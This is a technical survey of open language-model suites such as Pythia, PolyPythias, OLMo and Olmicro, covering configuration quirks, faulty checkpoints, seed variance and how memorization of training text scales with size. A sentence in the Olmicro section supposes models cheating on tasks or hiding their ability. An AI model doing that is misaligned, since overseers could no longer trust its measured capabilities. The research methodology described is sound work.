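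**Number format.** EleutherAI trained all the models in fp16, a 16-bit number format, except the 1.0B model. That model's loss jumped late in training and EleutherAI could not repair the run, so it switched the model to bf16, which covers a wider range of values less precisely. The repository notes record this exception, but the full configuration in the paper lists fp16 for the whole suite. Because the 1.0B model differs from the others in both format and shape, a break in a trend at that model alone is probably weak evidence about the effect of size. Ordinary benchmarks show no such break. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rises from 51.6% at 410M to 56.2% at 1.0B and 61.6% at 1.4B.

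**Starting weights.** The two largest models may have started from a different kind of random weights than the smaller ones. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned set of notes on the suite, reports that the configurations for the 6.9B and 12B models left out an initialization setting, so the training program used another method. It cites issue 135 on the project's GitHub page. EleutherAI's own documents don't mention this difference. The configuration in the paper gives one method for all sizes, and neither the 12B model card nor the *pythia-6.9b* card lists the difference among the known discrepancies.

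Until someone settles the matter, any claim that a behaviour first appears, or changes direction, between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters is open to doubt. The link between term frequency and task performance is much less so, since it already shows at 2.8 billion. LAMBADA accuracy also rises without a visible jump across the boundary, from 64.7% to 67.3% to 70.5%. EleutherAI saved every model at step 0, so anyone can check the report directly by measuring the spread of the untrained weights and seeing whether the same rule accounts for it at every size.

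**Hardware.** EleutherAI split each copy of the 6.9B model across two GPUs and each copy of the 12B model across four. Judging by the parameter counts, the embedding tables also differ slightly in size, with 50,304 rows in the six smaller models, 50,432 at 6.9B and 50,688 at 12B. The extra rows are probably padding that lets the table divide evenly between GPUs. Neither difference is likely to matter for a behavioural test.

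If the report about starting weights is correct, the best-matched pair in the suite is 6.9B and 12B, which share a learning rate, number format, width per head and method of initialization. But 12B is less than twice the size of 6.9B, so a difference between them could easily be noise. The widest range with few known faults is 70M to 410M, where the width per head and number format are constant, though the learning rate falls by more than a factor of three. Comparisons in this range also need care, because Lesci and colleagues found that the 70M and 160M models predicted the 12B model's memorization pattern less well than the 410M model did. Earlier work had found the two smaller models unstable in training.

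### The doubtful 2.8B models

Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models but left the 2.8B model out of their results because they found "a potential mismatch between the available checkpoints and the data order". A personal post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, tests whether EleutherAI trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile by mistake, which could explain the mismatch. With help from EleutherAI staff, its author trained the model from the published step-0 weights on each version of the Pile and measured how far each result was from the published checkpoints.

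The standard Pile came closer in every comparison. With 16 GPUs, for example, the distance was 2.36 after training on the standard text and 2.63 on the deduplicated text. The author also ran the test on the deduplicated 70M model, which nobody suspected. For that model, the deduplicated text came closer, at 113 against 122 after 1,000 steps. The author judged the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

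That verdict seems fair. The gaps are small compared with the distances themselves, because none of the retraining runs reproduced the published weights exactly, even with the right text. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which updates are added, which changes the rounding, and the tiny errors grow. But the gap went in the same direction each time for the 2.8B model and in the opposite direction for the control, which a general bias towards the standard Pile would not explain.

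If the explanation is right, the deduplicated 2.8B model cannot show the effect of deduplication. Memorization results for it are also unreliable, because a researcher would look up the wrong passages for each checkpoint. The term-frequency result is partly in doubt too, because Biderman and colleagues ran that analysis on the deduplicated models and counted how often each term appeared in the text that a checkpoint should have trained on. The 2.8B model is the smallest one with a clear effect, so the size at which the effect begins is somewhat uncertain, although the effect is just as strong at 12B. Benchmarks could not have revealed such a mistake, since the two 2.8B models score 64.7% and 65.1% on LAMBADA and the two versions differ by similar amounts at other sizes.

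Separately, the post reports that the uploaded files for the standard 2.8B model were corrupt. In two file formats, every checkpoint held the same weights, nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. In a third, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. With either of the first two formats, a study of how behaviour develops during training would find no change. With the third, a comparison of the standard and deduplicated models would compare the deduplicated model with itself. The two models have different scores on several benchmarks in the original paper, so the corruption probably happened later. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the post appeared, so whether a study is affected depends on when its researchers downloaded the model and in which format.

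### The smallest models and the seed study

After the main release, EleutherAI added models with 14 and 31 million parameters at the request of alignment researchers. The notes on Ecosyste.ms describe both as standard models, with deduplicated versions planned. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, however, the files under those names held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, when the standard models replaced them. This report is credible, but EleutherAI's notes do not confirm it.

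If this is true, any size trend that started from these two models before that date mixed models trained on two different corpora. Deduplication tends to reduce memorization, so the two smallest points would be too low and memorization would appear to rise more steeply with size than it does.

The report also affects PolyPythias, which uses ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, to measure how much results vary by chance. The original run at each size used seed 1234, and EleutherAI then trained nine more. EleutherAI describes the ten as identical apart from the seed, but at 14M and 31M the evaluation of the original run apparently used the deduplicated model, while the other nine had trained on the standard Pile. A gap between the original and the rest at those sizes could therefore come from the data, and the spread across all ten could overstate the effect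 of chance. Leaving out the original run avoids the problem and still leaves nine runs. The other three sizes are not affected.

A new seed in these runs changes both the starting weights and the data order, so even a correct set of seeds shows only the combined effect of the two. EleutherAI also lists versions of the 160M model in which only the data-order seed changes, and these let a researcher separate the two effects at that size.

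### Events that fall between checkpoints

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are fine for slow trends but not for quick changes early in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, studied a period in which the model does worse than chance at completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They retrained the 160M model for 10,000 steps and saved it every 50 steps through this period, because the published checkpoints were too far apart to show how performance changed. Performance was lowest at step 2,850.

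Their model is a substitute for the published one. The two differed in loss by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on. Events in the first 2,000 steps could therefore happen at different steps in the two runs.

The checkpoint spacing mainly weakens claims about when a behaviour appears and whether larger models acquire it sooner. If one size changes at step 2,100 and another at step 2,900, both changes first appear in the step-3,000 checkpoint. The spacing also limits studies of forgetting. Lesci and colleagues had to treat all the passages from 1,000 consecutive steps as if the model had trained on them at once, so they could not detect what it forgot within that window.

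Some checkpoints may be missing. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a user named yumpus reported that at least eight steps of the 12B model and one of the 1.0B model had no weight files. Researchers who need a particular step should confirm that its weight files exist before they settle on a study design.

### An audit list for any suite

The same checks work for other suites, and most of them need little or no training.

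1. **Compare the configuration files.** Put the files for all sizes side by side and write down every line that differs. Use the files themselves, since a table in a paper may leave out exceptions.
2. **Count the parameters.** Work out the totals with and without embeddings from the shapes of the weights. Note where depth, width or the number of heads fails to grow with size.
3. **Measure the untrained weights.** If the suite includes a checkpoint from step 0, compare the spread of its weights across sizes.
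4. **Print some batches.** Check what separates the documents, which part of the corpus the models never reached, and where any second pass begins. For Pythia, Lesci and colleagues write that no marker separates documents, while EleutherAI's notes describe one, and a single printed batch would settle the question.
5. **Test the match between checkpoints and text.** A model should predict the passages it has just trained on slightly better than the ones that come next. Use the probability of the whole passage as the score, because Lesci and colleagues found that simply counting correct tokens missed most of the effect in the 410M model. In very small models the effect may be too weak to find.
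6. **Compare the checkpoint files with each other.** Neighbouring checkpoints should differ, and so should models that were supposedly trained on different data.
7. **Record the exact version of every file.** Developers can replace a model without changing its name, so save the version identifier and the date of download.
8. **Check the spacing and the seeds.** Find out whether the checkpoints are close enough to catch the event in question, which sizes have repeated runs, and what a new seed changes.
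9. **Repeat the analysis without the doubtful models.** Drop each suspect size in turn and fit the trend again. A slope that depends on one suspect model should not support a claim about size.

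## Choosing among the other suites: GPT-Neo, OPT, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, Olmicro and MultiBERTs

No other suite matches Pythia's combination of many sizes, identical data and frequent checkpoints, but researchers use several of them for things Pythia lacks, such as larger models, newer architectures, post-trained versions or repeated runs at one size. The table compares them with Pythia. The checkpoint counts for GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM come from Biderman and colleagues (2023). Before relying on a point marked "unconfirmed", users should check the configuration files or ask the developers.

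| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining tokens per model | Same data at every size? | Same order at every size? | Public checkpoints | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 300 billion | Yes | Yes | 154 per model | None |
| GPT-Neo | 125M to 20B | About 400 to 470 billion from 2.7B up | No, the make-up varies | No | Up to 30 per model | None |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | About 300 billion | One corpus, not released | Unconfirmed | 2 per model | Some sizes (OPT-IML) |
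| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | About 341 to 366 billion | Nearly | Mostly, with skipped passages | 8 per model | Yes (BLOOMZ) |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7, from 111M to 13B | About 2 to 260 billion | Same corpus, different amounts | Unconfirmed | Final weights only | None |
| OLMo 1 | 1B and 7B | 2 and 2.46 trillion | Different amounts | Unconfirmed | More than 500 per model | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | About 4 to 6 trillion | Different amounts | Unconfirmed | Many, from several stages | Yes, stage by stage |
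| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | No | No | Many, from every stage | Yes, stage by stage |
| Olmicro | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | Different amounts | Unconfirmed | 1,707 in total | None |
| MultiBERTs | 1 size, 25 runs | Same for every run | Yes | Varied on purpose | 28 for each of 5 runs, final weights for all | None |
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14M to 410M, 10 runs each | 300 billion | Yes | Varied on purpose | 154 per run | None |

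### Four older families

GPT-Neo is mainly useful for repeating or checking earlier studies that used it, such as those of Carlini and Lin. Its training corpus is public and its largest model is bigger than Pythia's, but its models differ in too many other ways, as noted above, to isolate the effect of size. The three smallest, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, are the most comparable because they share a tokenizer and a training program. The 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, came from a different program and has a different layer design, so a trend that includes it mixes the effect of size with the effects of those changes. The 20-billion-parameter model also uses a different tokenizer, so a 50-token prompt contains a different amount of text, which affects any test that measures prompts in tokens.

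OPT, from Meta, covers the widest range, about 10 doublings from the smallest model to the largest, and is the only family in the table with more than one model above 32 billion parameters (66 and 175 billion). Researchers who find a trend in Pythia can use OPT to check whether it continues at larger sizes. All sizes trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 175-billion model had fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, far fewer than a developer would use today. If a behaviour weakens in the largest models, undertraining is one possible reason.

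OPT's training corpus isn't public, so researchers can't trace a behaviour to particular training text, and two checkpoints per model are too few to show when a behaviour develops. The 350-million-parameter model also applies layer normalization at a different point from the other sizes, so a kink in the trend at that size is poor evidence about the effect of scale.

BigScience, an open research collaboration, built BLOOM to handle 46 human languages, so it suits tests of whether an effect of size holds outside English. BigScience also released BLOOMZ, versions of the models post-trained on instructions, across the range of sizes. Few suites have matched base and post-trained models at so many sizes. BLOOM's main weakness is that it has no models between 7.1 and 176 billion parameters, a gap of more than four doublings, so the largest model strongly influences any fitted line. That model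 also trained for about 25 billion extra tokens on text it had already seen. Together with the skipped passages, this makes BLOOM a poor choice for measuring how memorization changes with size.

The AI chip company Cerebras trained Cerebras-GPT on the Pile, the same corpus as Pythia, with 20 tokens per parameter at every size. The suite shows how behaviour changes when training data grows in proportion to model size. It has no intermediate checkpoints, however, so researchers can't compare its models at equal token counts. Memorization is especially hard to study. The 111-million-parameter model trained on about 2.2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the Pile, while the 13-billion-parameter model trained on roughly three quarters of it. If a researcher draws test passages from the whole Pile, nearly all of them will be missing from the smallest model's training data, so memorization will seem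 to grow with size even if size itself has no effect.

Anyone using Cerebras-GPT should also check each model's parameterization, the rules for how the spread of its starting weights and the size of its updates change with network width. Cerebras trained the seven main models with the standard rules and tuned the learning rate by size. It also trained separate versions of some smaller models with newer rules, called μP, which are meant to let one learning rate work at every width. If a comparison mixes the two sets, differences between models could come from the parameterization rather than from size.

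Cerebras-GPT is most informative when compared with Pythia. The largest models in the two suites trained on similar amounts of the Pile, about 260 and 300 billion tokens, but the token counts for the smallest models differ by a factor of more than 100. If a behaviour depends on the amount of training text, the suites should give similar results at the largest sizes and diverge as the models get smaller. If the largest models disagree, the cause is probably another difference, such as the tokenizer or layer design, and a gap between the smallest models is weak evidence about the effect of data.

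### OLMo 1, 2 and 3

Ai2's OLMo models are the best choice for following one model from its first training step to a finished assistant, but they are weak for measuring the effect of size because they come in few sizes and the training differs between them.

Ai2's *Open Language Model* page lists the full training data for first-generation OLMo and more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 steps. But that generation has only two sizes, 1 and 7 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend with model size.

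OLMo 2 has four sizes, and the two smallest trained on nearly the same number of tokens. In the first and by far the longest stage of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4.0 trillion tokens and the 7-billion model on 3.9 trillion. The 13-billion model trained on 5 trillion, and the 32-billion model trained on up to 6 trillion, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page.

Equal tokens did not mean equal numbers of updates, however. Dividing the tokens by the steps at the end of this stage gives the batch size:

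| OLMo 2 model | Tokens in first stage | Steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4,001 billion | 1,907,359 | 2.1 million |
| 7B | 3,896 billion | 928,646 | 4.2 million |
| 13B | 5,001 billion | 596,057 | 8.4 million |

In OLMo 2, the batch size doubles with each larger model. When the 1-billion and 13-billion-parameter models have trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one has had a quarter as many updates. Comparing checkpoints at the same step number is worse, because the larger model has then trained on four times as much text. A study of OLMo 2 should match checkpoints by tokens and also report the number of updates.

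Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a separate collection of checkpoints from the start of the smallest model's run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of what models represent internally during pretraining, used 37 of them, saved every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens. Pythia's later checkpoints are the same number of steps and tokens apart, so the collection doesn't help with studying changes that happen between Pythia's checkpoints.

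The same study shows why token counts should come from the developer. It lists about 10 trillion tokens for an Olmo 3 7B checkpoint at step 1,413,814, but the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), gives at most 5.9 trillion for pretraining. The developers' figure works out at 4.2 million tokens per step, the same as for OLMo 2 7B, while 10 trillion would require about 7 million. An error of this size would badly distort any comparison at equal tokens.

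Ai2 also ran the second training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model three times, with the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a different order each time. Comparing the three results shows how much data order matters in that stage, but not how much whole training runs would vary.

Ai2 published OLMo 2 weights from separate stages of post-training. According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which used these models to study dialects, all four sizes have versions from after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and at the end of post-training. The 1-billion-parameter model has one more published version, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* page also provides weights for every 20 steps of that reinforcement learning. Researchers can use these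 weights to find the stage at which a behaviour such as flattery first rises, and then check whether the same stage is responsible at another size.

Olmo 3 has only two sizes, and their pretraining data differ. Ettinger and colleagues describe one pretraining mixture of about 6 trillion tokens, Dolma 3 Mix, but the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion. The two runs therefore can't have used identical text, and they may not have used the same proportions of each source. Ai2 released the actual training tokens, so researchers can compare the two mixtures directly.

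The later stages of training also differ. Both models went through mid-training on 100 billion curated tokens and then trained on long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. For the 32-billion model, Ai2 ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the results. No single sequence of text produced the merged weights, whereas a controlled suite is supposed to let researchers match each checkpoint to the data that produced it.

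Mid-training is also a problem for anyone who wants to test only base models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and step-by-step reasoning examples in it to prepare the models for post-training, so the finished "base" model has already trained on assistant-like text. Anyone testing whether flattery comes from ordinary web text should use the last checkpoint of the first stage instead.

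Among the post-trained versions, the Instruct models, which answer directly, make a better pair for comparing sizes than the Think models, which reason at length first, because Ai2 lists one set of post-training data for Instruct but separate sets for Think at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Instruct models still come from different releases. The 7-billion model is from the original launch in November 2025, and the 32-billion model is from version 3.1, which Ai2's *Olmo 3* post announced in an update that December. A third line, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, exists only at 7 billion.

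Olmo 3 is also useful for building a new suite. Ai2 published a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining mixture and a 10-billion-token sample of its mid-training mixture for experiments that use less compute.

### Olmicro

Olmicro comes closest to a modern replacement for Pythia. Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU. It scores below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean user forum's summary of the technical report. Many safety tests don't work on weak models, because a model that can't do a task can't show whether it would cheat on it or hide its ability. Ai2 reports that even Olmicro's smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

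The hybrid architecture uses Gated DeltaNet for four of every five layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state. The fifth is an ordinary attention layer, which can access each earlier token. This design saves memory on long inputs, but results may not carry over to models with attention in every layer. This is a particular concern for memorization tests, which depend on how a model uses the text in its prompt.

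PyTorchKR gives the design of each size:

| Olmicro model | Layers | Attention layers among them | Pretraining tokens | Share of all tokens from the two later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 10 | 2 | 423 billion | 32% |
| 450M | 15 | 3 | 754 billion | 21% |
| 810M | 15 | 3 | 1.42 trillion | 12% |
| 1.4B | 20 | 4 | 2.59 trillion | 7% |
| 2.7B | 30 | 6 | 5.07 trillion | 4% |

Every attention head has a width of 128, which avoids one of Pythia's irregularities. The 450M and 810M models have the same number of layers but different widths, so they are suited to studying the effect of width alone.

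Ai2 set the pretraining budget at 2,000 tokens per parameter, excluding embedding parameters, so tokens grow exactly in proportion to size measured this way. The growth looked slightly faster in the figures given earlier because they included embeddings, which make up a larger share of the small models. The ratio also limits how large the suite's models can be, because the pretraining corpus has about 6 trillion tokens and a model much above 3 billion parameters would run out of new text.

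The last column of the table shows a reason not to compare the finished models. Mid-training and long-context training together make up almost a third of the smallest model's training data but a twenty-fifth of the largest model's. If the curated text affects a behaviour, it probably affects the small models more, and the result would look like an effect of size. Comparing the checkpoints from the end of pretraining removes this problem.

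Olmicro has an advantage over Olmo 3 for experiments on the later stages of training. In Olmo 3, the optimizer, which computes the weight updates, keeps its internal state from one stage to the next. In Olmicro, the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from the weights alone with a new optimizer. A researcher can therefore start a mid-training experiment from any pretraining checkpoint without reproducing the state of an interrupted run.

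It is unconfirmed whether the five sizes share a data order. A shared recipe doesn't guarantee this, because two runs can draw on the same mixture in different orders. This matters most for memorization. If the order is the same, all five models trained on the same first 423 billion tokens, and a memorization test can draw its passages from those. If each size has its own random sample of the corpus, a passage that the smallest model trained on has only about an 85% chance of being in the largest model's training data. Printing the first few batches for two sizes from the released data and code would show whether the order is shared.

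Even with a shared order, the learning rates would differ. At 423 billion tokens, the smallest model has finished pretraining and its learning rate has reached zero, while the largest is about 8% of the way through its run. Comparing them at that point has the same flaw as comparing Pythia checkpoints at equal tokens per parameter.

Olmicro has no public post-trained models, so anyone who wants to compare assistants across its sizes has to do the post-training first. According to PyTorchKR, the technical report includes post-training experiments, in which the 2.7B model reached 77.3% on a set of 500 maths problems, but the release includes neither those models nor the code for them.

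The technical report estimates that training the suite's models on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips takes from 1 day for the smallest to 103 days for the largest. The four smaller models together would take about 41 days on one such machine, so a university group could realistically train them repeatedly with altered data. These estimates assume the chips reach half their top speed and have not been checked against measured times.

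### How much two runs of the same size differ

The suites discussed so far mostly have one run per size, so a difference between two sizes might be due to chance. MultiBERTs and PolyPythias address this by training models of the same size with different seeds.

MultiBERTs, which Thibault Sellam and colleagues released in 2022, contains 25 runs of BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. It is useful for studying methods, such as how many runs a bias test needs for a stable average. BERT fills in missing words rather than continuing text, so the runs can't be used to measure how much memorization of individual passages varies between runs of a model like Pythia. The suite has only one model size, so it also can't be used to test whether chance matters more in small models than in large ones.

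In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that continue text, with the ten runs per size described earlier, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Average accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size, and larger models did better on the tasks that were not too hard for all of them. For abilities like these, a trend across sizes is fairly reliable even with one run per size.

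Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers compared runs with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Between runs of the same size, κ settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means p is about 0.63. Two models with the same size, recipe and accuracy would then disagree on more than a third of the questions. Showing that a larger model "learned" to answer a particular question therefore requires several runs at each size.

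Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, those with seeds 3 and 4, also had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. No run at the four smaller sizes did. With only ten runs, the true failure rate at 410M could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so it is hard to say whether larger models fail more often. The original 410M run was not one of the two, but in a suite with a single run per size, there is no way to know whether a run has failed like this.

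Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run as an outlier when its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule can miss bad runs when a size has more than one. If two of ten runs are equally bad and the other eight have identical accuracy, the two lie only 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Looking for jumps in the training loss is a useful second check.

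Gender bias, the study's most safety-relevant measure, varied a lot between runs. The researchers think this reflects small, unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Either way, a trend based on one run per size could easily be noise on such tests.

If a behavioural score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs of the same size, the difference between one run at each of two sizes has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. A gap smaller than about 5.7 points, or two standard deviations, could easily be due to chance. Averaging ten runs at each size lowers that threshold to about 1.8 points.

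PolyPythias also shows that the length of training can change a size trend. Between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Pythia's fixed budget therefore hurt its small models on some tasks. A size trend measured at the last checkpoint includes that decline as well as the benefit of more parameters.

**Separating weights from data order.** In the main PolyPythias runs, changing the seed changes the training passages as well as their order. The training program shuffles whole documents before cutting the text into passages, so the words before a given sentence can differ from run to run. This matters for memorization tests, which prompt a model with the preceding text.

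To separate this effect from that of the starting weights, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection includes three 160M runs that change only the data order and three that change only the weights. With the original run, that gives four runs for each cause. If the two causes act independently, the variances should add:

variance with both changed ≈ variance from data order + variance from starting weights

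If nearly all the variation in memorization comes from data order, for instance, fixing the order across sizes removes most of the noise. If the variation comes from the starting weights, a shared order is not enough, and each size needs several runs.

Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread in scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten runs. The six extra runs can therefore detect a large difference between the two causes but not a moderate one. They also cover only one small model size.

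Above 410 million parameters, there is little public evidence about how much results vary by chance between training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that another group trained on 210 billion tokens each, but that group did not publish the intermediate checkpoints. In September 2026 Google engineers repeated the first two training stages of Olmo 3 7B from scratch on the company's own chips and software. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, report that the result matched the original on held-out tests. This shows that the recipe is complete and makes it less likely that the original run was an outlier, but one repeat isn't enough to measure how much runs vary. Repeats at larger sizes are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for Olmo 3 32B, including post-training,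 cost about 2.75 million dollars.

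## Measuring memorization across model sizes in GPT-Neo and Pythia

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem when the text is private or under copyright. GPT-Neo and Pythia are good for studying this because their training text is public, so anyone can compare it with a model's output. The results depend heavily on which passages researchers test and what they count as a match.

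### What counts as extractable

Most studies use a definition from Carlini and colleagues. Let s be a piece of text and p the k tokens that come before it. Then s is extractable from a model with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

- The training data contains p followed directly by s.
- Given p as a prompt, the model produces exactly s by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the token it rates most probable.

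Suppose the training data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If a model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. If it gets even one digit wrong, the number is not extractable.

To run the test, a researcher draws passages from the training corpus, splits each into a prompt and a continuation, and checks whether the model's output matches the continuation. The extraction rate is the share of passages that match. Carlini and colleagues used the last 50 tokens of each passage as the continuation and everything before them as the prompt. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation as the common choice.

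### Uniform and balanced samples

Testing the whole Pile on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model would have taken more than 30 years on one GPU, so Carlini and colleagues tested samples drawn in two ways.

A uniform sample gives every passage in the corpus the same chance of selection, so the extraction rate estimates how much of the corpus a model can reproduce. But a uniform sample is poor for studying repetition, because passages that occur hundreds of times are rare. A random sample of 50,000 passages covers at most 0.02% of the Pile and would include almost none of these repeated passages.

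A sample balanced by duplication has equal numbers of passages from each level of repetition. For each passage length, the researchers took 1,000 passages that occur 6 to 8 times in the Pile, 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times, and so on. This shows how the extraction rate changes with repetition and how high it gets for the most repeated text. The overall rate across the sample doesn't estimate the rate for the whole Pile, because it depends on the mix of passages the researchers chose.

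The best-known finding about size is that memorization rises by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. It comes from the balanced sample, where a straight line explained 99.8% of the variation between the four sizes. In the uniform sample, with passages of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model reproduced the ending of 4% and the largest 7%, a rise of about 1.8 points per tenfold increase, less than a tenth as much. The prompts were also longer there, so the two slopes aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller slope is the better starting point for estimating how much of a real corpus a larger model will expose.

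### Is it memorization or better prediction?

Larger models predict text better, even text they never trained on, so a rising extraction rate might reflect better prediction rather than memorization. Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving the same passages to OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the balanced sample correctly, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40%. The rate for GPT-2 models did not grow with size, and most of their correct completions were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

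The control also gives a minimum estimate of memorization from the uniform sample. At least 1% of the Pile, or about 8 of its 825 gigabytes, is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from the largest GPT-2 model.

### Why the numbers did not carry over to other families

Carlini and colleagues expected their results to replicate cleanly in the other model families they tested. The trend went in the same direction, but the amounts of memorization differed.

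Google's T5 models are trained to fill in blanks, so the researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model restored every missing token. Larger T5 models memorized more, but the 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorized 3.5% of passages that occur 100 times in its corpus, compared with 53.6% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Some of this gap may arise because filling in scattered blanks and continuing a text are different tasks.

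More repetition did not consistently increase memorization in T5 either. The models memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Removing duplicates from the corpus reduced memorization only for passages that were repeated less often. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, a model memorized 3.6% after ordinary training and 1.2% after training on a version of the corpus without exact repeats. For passages with more than about 100 copies, removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the process missed many near-copies. Cleaner data is also one possible reason for OPT's much lower rates, described earlier.

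### Can a small model predict what a large one will memorize?

Before paying for a full training run, a developer with sensitive text in the corpus may want to know whether a particular passage will be extractable from the model. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth et al., 2023) used Pythia to test two less expensive ways to predict this: training a smaller model on the same data, or stopping the large run early.

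They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of every 2,048-token training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. Testing only the start of each passage saved computing, because running all the text through a model takes about a third as much computing as training the model. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of the passages, or about 2.4 million.

The researchers then used the passages each smaller model memorized to predict which ones the largest model would memorize. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized. The last column gives how much each smaller model memorized, which follows from its precision, its recall and the 1.62%.

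| Pythia model | Precision | Recall | Share of passages memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.33% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.49% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.69% |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.89% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.97% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 1.17% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 1.46% |
| 12B | – | – | 1.62% |

The memorized share grows about fivefold as the number of parameters grows 170-fold. The learning rate differences described earlier could account for some of this growth.

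Precision is high throughout, so if a small model has memorized a passage, a larger one almost certainly will too. But a developer mostly needs to know that a larger model won't memorize a passage the small one hasn't, and the small models' recall is too low to show this. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 sensitive passages that are typical of the whole. The 12-billion-parameter model would memorize about 162. The 70-million-parameter model would identify 32 of these and miss 130, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter model would miss 33.

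GPT-Neo shows nearly the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues published how many passages each model memorized that another did not, and those counts are enough to calculate precision and recall. Using the 125-million model to predict what the 6-billion one memorizes gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.31. Pythia's 160M model, which is the same size when embeddings are excluded, has 0.95 and 0.29. The two studies used different passages and prompt lengths, so low recall is probably not specific to Pythia.

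Early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model were no better at predicting which passages it would finally memorize. After 16% of training, the model had memorized only half of the passages in its final memorized set (a recall of 0.5), with a precision of 0.92. Recall reached 0.71 after 58% of training and 0.92 after 86%. Biderman and colleagues originally reported much higher recall for early checkpoints because of an error in their analysis code, so anyone citing these results should use the corrected version.

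For the same amount of computing, a fully trained smaller model forecasts memorization better than a partly trained larger one. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model in full takes about 58% of the computing of the 12-billion run and gives a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the 12-billion model stopped at that point. The fully trained 1.4-billion model takes about an eighth of the computing of the full 12-billion run and has a recall of 0.55, while the partly trained 12-billion model has a recall of 0.50 with slightly more computing. The smaller models' advantage disappears below about a tenth of the full budget.

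These results changed little when the researchers required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, or when they used the deduplicated Pythia models. With 64 tokens, recall for the 70-million-parameter model fell from 0.20 to 0.14.

### Looking inside the model for earlier signs

Exact reproduction appears late in training, so another signal might give an earlier warning. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues followed 128 passages through the training of six Pythia sizes in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026). The finished model had memorized half of the passages. The memorized and unmemorized halves each included rare passages and passages with more than five copies in the corpus.

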